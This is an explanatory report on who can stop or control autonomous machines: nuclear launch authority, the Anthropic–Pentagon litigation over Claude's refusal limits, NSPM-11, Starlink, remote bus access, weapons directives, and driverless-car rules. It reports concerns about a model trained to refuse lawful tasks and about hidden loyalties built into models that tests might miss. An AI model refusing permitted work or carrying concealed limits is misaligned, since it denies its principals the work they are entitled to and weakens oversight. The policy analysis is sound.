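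### One person and the nuclear arsenal

The United States already lets one person order the use of nuclear weapons with few checks. The president confirms his identity with a code and gives the order. Advisers may argue with him, but none can veto the order, and the two-person rule for launch crews only divides the power to carry it out.

In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and eventually forced him out. Officers may refuse an unlawful nuclear order, but nobody seems sure what would happen next. In 2017, a senator asked Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded America's nuclear forces, and he said he didn't know exactly.

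The usual defence of this arrangement is speed. If enemy missiles are on their way, the president may have only minutes to respond before they destroy American missiles on the ground, and an enemy might attack if it thought a committee had to meet first. This is a serious argument for letting one person order retaliation, but a weaker one for letting one person start a nuclear war, because a president considering a first strike usually has time to consult.

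Some members of Congress have proposed barring the president from using nuclear weapons first without a declaration of war from Congress. Opponents reply that a public debate would warn the enemy, and that allies might stop trusting American protection. Congress has never passed such a bill.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies military software may also have power over the army that uses it. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over how much power a supplier should have.

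American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing laws didn't address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

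On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws. His department ordered Claude removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon.

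The government's case would apply even if Anthropic had good motives. Voters in a democracy choose the people who command the army, and they didn't elect Amodei. Soldiers also need to know that their equipment will work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also said that the company's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them for permission for an exception to one of the limits. A missile-defence crew with 24 seconds to launch would not have time to get that permission.

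The two sides also disagreed about an incident during a military operation overseas. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

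On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, but she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. She also found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a Claude model after delivering it. The company therefore had no technical means of enforcing the two limits, which existed only in the contract.

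On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and that such restrictions had stopped it from doing things government users asked for. This law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's function, and the majority held that training a model to refuse counts as manipulation, whatever the reason. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", as RedState reported. But the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

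Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop sabotage and deception, not restrictions that a company openly adopts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that under the majority's reading, the government might be able to designate any company that can push out a software update or cut off a customer who hasn't paid.

The rulings differ partly because the laws do. The law in the California case refers to sabotage and subversion by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case refers to "any person". The judges also focused on different kinds of control. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't interfere with a model already in use, whereas Katsas was concerned with what the company could train into a model before delivery.

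That second kind of control is harder to rule out. According to an Anthropic court filing quoted in Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*, the government stopped claiming that the company had an "operational veto" over Claude. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build limits into a future model and that the Pentagon's tests might not catch them. Such secret limits are close to the hidden loyalties that Davidson and his co-authors describe, and tests can miss them.

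But the same could be true of any supplier. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the model a "fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI model. That supports checking every supplier more closely, more than excluding one. The government could reply that it has special reason to worry about a supplier that openly says it doesn't want its product to follow some lawful orders.

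Each side has described the other as the unchecked agent. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

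### A rule against off switches

While the lawsuits were under way, the White House turned the Pentagon's position into policy. NSPM-11, a memorandum Trump signed on 5 June 2026, directs national security agencies to make sure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system they depend on. A company also can't significantly change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

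The memorandum tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. Breaking Defense reported that an exception would allow the National Security Agency to keep using Anthropic's Mythos, even though the government had officially called the company a risk.

The rule covers anything a supplier is able to do, whatever its intentions. That is sensible, because a hacker, a foreign spy or the company's next owner might use a switch that a friendly company never uses. But stopping suppliers from restraining the government also removes one of the few outside checks on how the government uses AI. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying the law. However, these officials all work for the president, and the only people the memorandum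 requires agencies to tell about exceptions are two of his advisers.

### Starlink in Ukraine

A company that runs a service can switch it off for any customer, which Anthropic couldn't do with the models it had delivered. Starlink, the satellite internet network owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, became essential to Ukraine's army soon after Russia invaded in February 2022. Soldiers used it to communicate and control drones.

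That September, Ukraine wanted to attack Russian warships near Crimea with explosive boats that relied on Starlink. The network didn't cover the area, and Musk refused an urgent request to turn it on. He said doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had cut off existing coverage, but corrected this after publication. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk did order coverage cut off over parts of southern Ukraine later that September, during a Ukrainian advance. SpaceX disputed the report.

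Musk, a private citizen, was deciding where Ukraine could fight, and its voters had no way to overrule him. That was a problem even though he may have been right that the attack could have escalated the war, and he had no obligation to provide a service for every military purpose. In Pettit's terms, the army was at his mercy even when the network worked perfectly.

The same control later helped Ukraine. In February 2026, after the Ukrainian government asked for help, SpaceX cut off terminals that Russian forces had been using without permission. Removing the company's ability to disconnect users would have prevented this. The harder question is who should be able to disconnect them, and with whose agreement.

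### Buses that a manufacturer could stop

Civilian vehicles have the same problem. In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, drove two electric buses into a disused mine to test them away from outside signals. One was made by the Dutch company VDL and the other by the Chinese company Yutong. Ruter found that Yutong had access to its bus over the mobile network for software updates and fault diagnosis, including access to the systems controlling the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could have stopped the bus or made it unusable. The Dutch bus couldn't receive updates over the air.

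The test didn't show that Yutong had ever misused its access or that anyone could steer a bus from China. Yutong said it followed local laws and used the data for maintenance. Remote updates are useful, as Waymo's recalls show, but the connection that delivers them could also disable thousands of vehicles at once.

Ruter's remedies were fairly modest. It planned stricter security requirements for new buses and ways to delay incoming signals. The delay would give Ruter time it didn't have before to inspect an update and intervene before it reached a bus. This would usually do little harm, since a bus can wait a day for most new software, but it would also hold up an urgent repair.

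In January 2025, the US Commerce Department adopted a rule banning new passenger vehicles that use software from companies linked to China or Russia to connect to outside networks or to drive themselves. The software ban starts with 2027 models, and a ban on connection hardware follows with 2030 models. The rule applies only to vehicles weighing less than 10,001 pounds, so it wouldn't cover a city bus like the one in Oslo.

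A ban is simpler than inspecting every update, and a government at odds with China has good reason to deny Chinese companies remote access to millions of cars. But a ban doesn't limit the power of the companies still allowed in the market. An American manufacturer can also change its whole fleet with one update, and so could a hacker who broke into its systems.

### What would divided control look like?

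Madison's answer to concentrated power was to divide it, and governments could divide control of the machines in the same way. The supplier could write each software update, while the army or bus company tests it and holds the key needed to install it. Neither could then change the software alone. This would protect against a supplier that wanted to disable a fleet, but not against a fault that the tests missed.

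Command could also be divided. Forethought suggests that orders to military AI should pass through several officials or need the approval of several senior officers, possibly with a judge able to block them. Each extra approval makes misuse less likely but also makes the system more likely to fail in an emergency, as with the safety switches on nuclear weapons. Armies could therefore require more approvals to use machines inside their own country than to shoot down missiles.

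Buying from several suppliers reduces the damage any one of them can do. Suppose a supplier has a 2 percent chance of betraying its customer or letting a hacker in over some period. An army with one supplier has a 2 percent chance of losing control of all its machines. With three independent suppliers, each providing a third of the machines, the chance of losing them all is about one in 125,000. But the chance of losing at least a third rises to almost 6 percent. If a few battalions are enough for a coup, a third of an army may be too. The suppliers also have to be independent. If all three build on the same AI model, one hidden flaw could affect every machine.

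The White House memorandum also calls for multiple suppliers, mainly to bring in the best models quickly and avoid depending on one company. Competition makes each supplier easier to replace, so a supplier's refusal is a weaker check on the government. If one company won't allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance, the government can switch to one that does. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers.

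For that reason, the most important limits probably belong in law rather than in contracts. If Congress prohibited certain autonomous weapons or kinds of surveillance, the ban would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used. It would also address the complaint that unelected executives were making military policy, because voters could replace the legislators who wrote it. If Congress instead allowed these uses, a company that objected could still refuse to sell its products for them, but it would have a weaker claim to impose its own limits on the military.

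Legislatures are slow, however, and they can't oversee what they don't know about. Much of the military's use of AI is secret, and Congress depends on the Pentagon for information, much as California depended on Cruise. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on the memorandum, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, and The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Reports directly from suppliers would give Congress a source of information outside the Pentagon. But a supplier that wants its next contract may hesitate to report something that embarrasses its customer. Congress would therefore also need inspectors who have security clearances and access to the machines' logs, and whom neither the Pentagon nor its suppliers could remove.

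## What do military and road rules now require?

Inspectors of that kind are rare in weapons rules and much more common in road rules. For each rule, it helps to ask who must be able to stop the machine, who checks that they can, and what happens if they can't.

### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomous weapons, requires the armed forces to design them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the phrase requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but doesn't require them to control it manually.

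Suppose a commander wants a drone to search a stretch of desert for half an hour and attack any missile launcher it finds. An officer studies the area, picks the time and restricts the drone to launchers, but nobody approves the individual attacks. The directive allows this if senior officials have approved the weapon, so it doesn't require a human in the loop.

The directive doesn't always require a human on the loop either. Operators of "operator-supervised" weapons must be able to end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Other autonomous weapons must stay within the time and area their commander intended, or else break off or ask for instructions. The Department of Defense's general AI principles, which also apply to weapons, call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The directive doesn't specify how quickly deactivation must work,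 or whether it must still be possible after launch.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the armed forces use it. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. At the second review, the officials must confirm that testers considered what an enemy might do, that trained operators can understand the weapon's controls, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

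Some weapons don't need this senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.
- Supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks.
- Supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles.
- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

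The defensive exemptions apply only to weapons that target equipment rather than people. The case for exempting a ship's gun is that the crew may die if the gun fires too late. That reason is weaker for a gun on an uncrewed boat, where wrongly vetoing a shot might lead only to the loss of the boat. The directive doesn't cover mines, even a sea mine that selects which submarine to attack.

If a weapon fails the review, the armed forces aren't supposed to develop or use it. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need". The people who test weapons, approve them and waive reviews all belong to the same department. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the department has revealed little about which weapons have gone through the process.

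Congress has added a partial outside check. As Basumallik and colleagues describe, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of granting a waiver, explaining the reason and how long it expects the waiver to last. It must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The committees can ask questions and withhold money, but they don't approve each weapon. The Pentagon also doesn't have to send a new notice if a waiver lasts longer than it predicted.

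### What changed in 2026

Pentagon officials often describe their policy as stricter than the directive is. One told NOTUS in June, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", and said the directive maintains that this has always been the case. That may accurately describe current practice, depending on what counts as critical. But the directive sets out how to approve weapons that attack without a human making that decision, so the practice could change without anyone breaking the rule.

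The joint targeting doctrine guides how American forces choose what to attack. The military approved a new version in April without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and it predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Humans would then be on the loop rather than in the loop.

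The passage is a forecast in a chapter on the future, and it doesn't authorise any particular weapon. The same document warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. It also says "unambiguous ethical guidelines" are needed but doesn't supply them. The latest public version dates from 2018, so the public can't easily weigh these passages against one another.

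The guidelines could have come from a revised directive. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue one. The memorandum calls for faster deployment but also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An army could meet that definition by correcting a drone's software after the drone had attacked the wrong truck.

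No revised directive appears to have become public by 5 December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. An earlier law requires it to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change, so some members of Congress could know about a revision before the public does. Until a new text appears, outsiders can hold the Pentagon only to the 2023 version.

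Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about a revision weakening the rules because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Soldiers have a strong interest in weapons that don't kill them by mistake, but a less direct interest in protecting foreign civilians. And in a January memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

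On 30 September, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for drones and robots (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. A memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for proposing a commander to the president and aims for the command to begin work by 1 October 2027. A new command of this type needs a law (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass one.

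One headquarters could notice a shared fault that five programmes had each dismissed as bad luck. But the command's stated mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces rapidly, which gives its commander a reason to see testing as a delay. It will therefore need testers who don't report to the commander. The Senate committee's draft defence bill gives much of this testing to the Pentagon's operational test office. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

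### The unfinished defence bill

Congress sets defence policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. If the draft became law, Congress would for the first time have set detailed rules for autonomous weapons in statute, and the Pentagon could not rewrite them by itself.

The draft comes closer than the directive to a general duty to be able to stop the machine. As Liang describes it, weapons would need:

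- Supervision by human operators.
- A way to intervene or end the weapon's operation.
- Fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control.
- Enough monitoring data for the people in charge.
- Records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The Pentagon would also keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are valuable evidence because they are usually more common than disasters. If a drone locks onto an ambulance but breaks off in time, its engineers can find the same fault as they would if it had attacked.

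Requiring a way to intervene won't help if the supervisor has too little time to use it. A ship's gun might satisfy the draft because it has a stop button, even if the gun fires before the supervisor can press the button. A stronger rule would require either tests showing that ordinary operators can stop the weapon in time or limits that work without an operator.

The draft bans lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). How much this prohibits depends on the meaning of "appropriate", which the directive also leaves undefined. The draft also refers to "ultimate human responsibility", a phrase found in Senator Mark Kelly's separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Kelly's bill defines the phrase as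 an ability that a human must have. This is better than a definition based only on blame, because a commander can be blamed for a weapon they could not control.

Another provision bans the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have banned AI from choosing nuclear targets, but this provision does not. Like most of the nuclear powers' promises, it therefore allows software to heavily influence what the decision-maker sees.

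The House of Representatives preferred to leave more to the Pentagon. Its committee's draft gives the department a year to update its policy, which would have to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. The full House passed its bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, and the bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

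The bill still has no final text. On 14 July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats opposed the motion because of the war with Iran and the size of the budget, not the rules on autonomous weapons. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still listed negotiating and passing the bill among Congress's unfinished work. On 5 December, Hegseth was pressing Congress to approve the defence budget while members argued over the bill's provisions on Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*.

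Congress may not pass the law for the new command either. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about it in the House. If Congress passes no defence bill before its term ends in early January, the drafts will lapse and the next Congress, with Democrats in control of both chambers, will have to start again.

### Britain, China and Russia

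Other governments also allow themselves to use weapons that act alone. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but that involvement may consist of supervising the weapon as it operates or setting its limits beforehand. Britain's position is therefore close to the American one. A British commander could send out a drone that nobody can recall, if its limits suit the circumstances.

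China sounds stricter. In 2018, it told the United Nations that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A 2022 Chinese working paper described unacceptable weapons as ones that are lethal, operate without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that take them beyond what people expected.

If a weapon must have all of these features to be unacceptable, the ban would cover almost nothing. An army has little use for a weapon that kills indiscriminately and that its own soldiers can't stop. A weapon with an off switch would also fall outside the definition, even if nobody could reach the switch in time. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, calls China's position strategically ambiguous and points to Chinese military purchasing requests for AI that can identify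 and strike targets on land, at sea and in space.

Russia accepts that people should keep control of weapons but holds that each state should decide what form the control takes. Under that approach, no other country could show that Russia had broken its own standard. A Russian diplomat told a UN debate in May 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control, and that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different".

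Only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in Spain in early 2026 signed its declaration, even though it was not legally binding. Britain signed, but the United States, China, Russia and Israel did not.

### The talks in Geneva

The main international talks on autonomous weapons have been held for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support.

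In 2023, a group of government experts agreed that states must not use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. It also agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can attack and how long, where and on what scale it operates. Such limits on a weapon's authority still work when people are too slow to intervene. The group's 2025 working draft added the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgement", the word the United States prefers, with "control", the word most campaigners want.

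In September 2026, the experts reached consensus on the elements of a possible set of rules, but didn't settle whether the rules would be legally binding. The following month, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate these weapons. The resolution doesn't oblige anyone to negotiate. The United States and Russia voted against a similar one in 2025.

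The convention's members met in Geneva in November and gave the experts two more years, in a decision reached on 21 November. Anews reports that the experts will develop an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and recommend in 2028 whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

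Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Her view is reasonable, because the members have now agreed to write an instrument rather than only discuss one. But any government that dislikes the result in 2028 can refuse to make it binding, and weapons may change a lot before then.

### Do autonomous weapons need a new law?

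The United States has long maintained in these talks that the existing laws of war are enough, because they already forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon. American diplomats argue that autonomy can make attacks more precise. They consider human control the wrong basis for a rule, because what matters to them is whether the weapon carries out its commander's intentions. For example, a soldier who fires an unguided rocket by hand fully controls the launch but has very little control over what the rocket hits.

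Russia also considers existing law sufficient. It objects to moving the talks to the General Assembly, where it would have no veto. Both governments reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules at the November conference.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps develop the laws of war, agrees that existing law applies to these weapons but is concerned that their users may be unable to follow it. The law requires a commander to judge whether a target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and what precautions are possible. A commander who doesn't know what, when or where a weapon will attack has to make those judgements about an attack that may happen in circumstances nobody foresaw.

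The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects people can't predict. It would allow others only in places without civilians, with limits on their targets, duration, area and scale, and under human supervisors who can step in and switch them off. A Phalanx on a warship at sea could meet most of these conditions, but a drone that hunts soldiers in a city could not.

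The American argument is right that a person's approval doesn't make a strike lawful or accurate, and the Red Cross's limits are useful partly because they don't depend on approval alone. The argument is weaker on verification, because the law of war sets no numerical limit on the size of the area or the length of the search, and each government judges its own weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires many states to check whether a new weapon would be legal, but they don't have to publish the result or show anyone else the evidence.

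The Red Cross's proposal has difficulties too. "Unpredictable" needs a threshold, because every weapon sometimes misses. Soldiers are also lawful targets, so a ban on targeting people might rule out a machine that would defend a base against infantry more accurately than frightened guards would. The case for the ban rests partly on the fact that software struggles to recognise civilians and surrendering soldiers, and software may get better at this. But the Red Cross also objects on ethical grounds to letting sensors and software decide to kill a person, and better software wouldn't resolve that objection.

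The same convention already sets precise limits on one kind of weapon that works without an operator. Under a 1996 protocol, at least 90 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must disable enough of the rest that no more than one in 1,000 mines still works after 120 days. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer could show this by testing 3,000 mines and finding that none still worked. Governments can therefore agree on numerical limits when they want to, though no international inspector checks the mines.

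Countries that want a treaty could also negotiate one elsewhere, as they did with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines after the Geneva talks produced only restrictions. The United States, China and Russia never joined the mine treaty. Without them, a treaty on autonomous weapons would bind many buyers and some manufacturers, but not the armies most likely to use the fastest weapons.

### Who answers for a car with no driver?

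Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car travels "autonomously" only if its own equipment controls it and no person is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A car that needs a person to watch the road is legally an ordinary car with a driver. This prevents a company from advertising a car as self-driving while relying on the person inside to catch its mistakes.

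Before the government can authorise a self-driving car, a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, has to take responsibility for how the car drives. The company must be of good repute, have enough money to meet its obligations and be able to keep the car safe throughout its life. The government must also set safety principles under which authorised cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than that of the average driver and, as with Waymo's record, harder to test.

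The Act provides for two kinds of journey. In the first, a person in the car, called the user-in-charge, may have to take over when the car signals them to. This person can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but is still responsible for things like insurance. The car must give them enough time to respond and deal safely with the situation if they don't. In the second, nobody in the car has this role, and a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle and deal with problems such as breakdowns.

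The Act thus moves the blame away from a person who could not have prevented a crash. It wouldn't have protected the operator in Tempe, because her job was to monitor the road. Under a separate 2018 law, if an insured self-driving car causes an accident, the insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victims don't have to prove what was wrong with the software.

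If a company breaks the rules, the government can order it to fix the problem, fine it, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Withholding safety information from the government, or giving it false information, can be a crime, and managers may go to prison for it. Independent inspectors will investigate serious incidents to find their causes rather than assign blame, much as air accident investigators do. Most of this is still untested, because the government planned to bring the full Act into force only in the second half of 2027, though it planned to introduce permits for some taxi and bus services earlier.

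United Nations rules on cars apply at the design stage. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that can keep themselves in a motorway lane. When such a car signals the driver to take over, it normally has to wait at least ten seconds before starting an emergency stop. At 130 kilometres per hour, the regulation's current limit, a car travels about 360 metres in that time, so the software has to keep driving safely while it waits. If the driver never responds, the car must stop by itself. This fallback is essential because some drivers in experiments took more than 25 seconds to take over.

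A broader draft UN regulation, which a working group approved in January 2026, covers automated driving systems. It requires a manufacturer to present a safety case, submit to an audit of its safety management, pass tests on tracks and roads, and report problems after the cars go on sale. The draft sets these requirements instead of listing every manoeuvre, which is a sensible response to the limits of testing before release. Its strength will depend on whether national authorities have engineers who can find flaws in a manufacturer's safety case.

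### American rules for driverless cars

The federal government doesn't approve driving software before companies put it on the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, most of which cover things like brakes and airbags. No general federal rule requires that anyone outside a driverless car be able to stop it.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, does most of its checking after vehicles are on the road. Companies must report serious crashes involving automated driving within five days. These include crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian or cyclist. Many lesser crashes must be reported monthly. If NHTSA finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, it can order a recall, though companies usually recall vehicles before being ordered to. It can also penalise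 companies for hiding information. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports on the San Francisco crash.

States decide who may drive on their roads. In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test self-driving cars with a human driver, to test them without one, and to offer them to the public. Another state agency regulates paid rides. A driverless car must be able to bring itself to a reasonably safe state when its software fails, and the company must maintain a communication link with it, but neither requirement guarantees that a remote worker can brake the car.

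Since July 2026, California police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have also been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance, which the company must report to the department. The notice doesn't carry an ordinary driver's fine, but it gives the department evidence that didn't originate with the company, which California lacked after the Cruise crash.

The department can suspend a permit if the cars are unsafe or the company has misrepresented their safety, and an urgent suspension takes effect before any hearing. Its 2026 rules also let it restrict the size of a fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather the cars drive. The November ban on Waymo's freeway driving shows why these narrower restrictions are useful. If the department could only have suspended the whole service, it might have hesitated, because that would have taken cars with a good injury record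 off city streets.

### Why roads have inspectors and weapons don't

The rules differ most in who verifies them:

| Rule | Who must be able to stop the machine? | Who verifies this? | What if they can't? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Operators of supervised weapons; other weapons must keep to limits on time and area | Pentagon officials and testers | No approval, unless the deputy secretary waives the review |
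| Senate committee's draft (not law) | Human operators | Mainly the Pentagon's test office, with reports to Congress | The weapon would break the law, but the Pentagon would do most of the enforcing |
| Britain's 2024 Act | The car itself; a user-in-charge may take over when asked, or a licensed operator oversees it | The government, with independent inspectors after incidents | Orders, fines, suspension or prosecution |
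| US federal road rules | No general requirement | The manufacturer first, then NHTSA after problems appear | Recall or penalties |
| California | The car itself, with a link to the company | The Department of Motor Vehicles | Restriction or suspension |

The rules in Britain and California rely on a self-driving car to stop itself from making a bad manoeuvre, and on an outside body that can take it off the road if it doesn't. Neither requires a person who can stop every bad manoeuvre. The outside body acts far too slowly to prevent a single swerve, but it is an effective check on the fleet. An autonomous weapon may have equally good internal limits, but no outside body can collect its records, inspect it and suspend its use.

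This is partly because a company needs the state's permission to use the roads, while a state needs nobody's permission to arm itself. Secrecy is also easier to justify for weapons. When a regulator reveals that a driverless taxi fails to recognise certain road signs, other companies can fix the same fault, but an army that reveals which trucks its drone fails to recognise helps the enemy choose trucks the drone will miss.

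International inspection of weapons is still possible in some cases. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit chemical plants and take samples, and American and Russian officers used to count each other's nuclear missiles under the New START treaty. But a drone's need for human approval may be only a software setting, which its owner could change soon after the inspectors left. Physical limits, such as a small magazine or a short range, would be much easier to verify.

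People harmed by an autonomous weapon also have fewer remedies than people harmed by a self-driving car. A cyclist hit by a self-driving car in Britain can claim from its insurer. American law generally doesn't let foreign civilians claim compensation for harm in combat, although commanders can choose to make condolence payments. International courts can try individuals for war crimes, but a prosecutor usually has to prove intent or something close to it. If an officer followed the rules and the software made an unforeseen mistake, there may be no crime to prosecute.

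A government could still oversee its own weapons much as a road regulator oversees vehicles, without admitting foreign inspectors, if it had independent inspectors of its own with the power to suspend a weapon's use. The Senate committee's draft would create some of the records those inspectors would need, but the Pentagon would keep the records.
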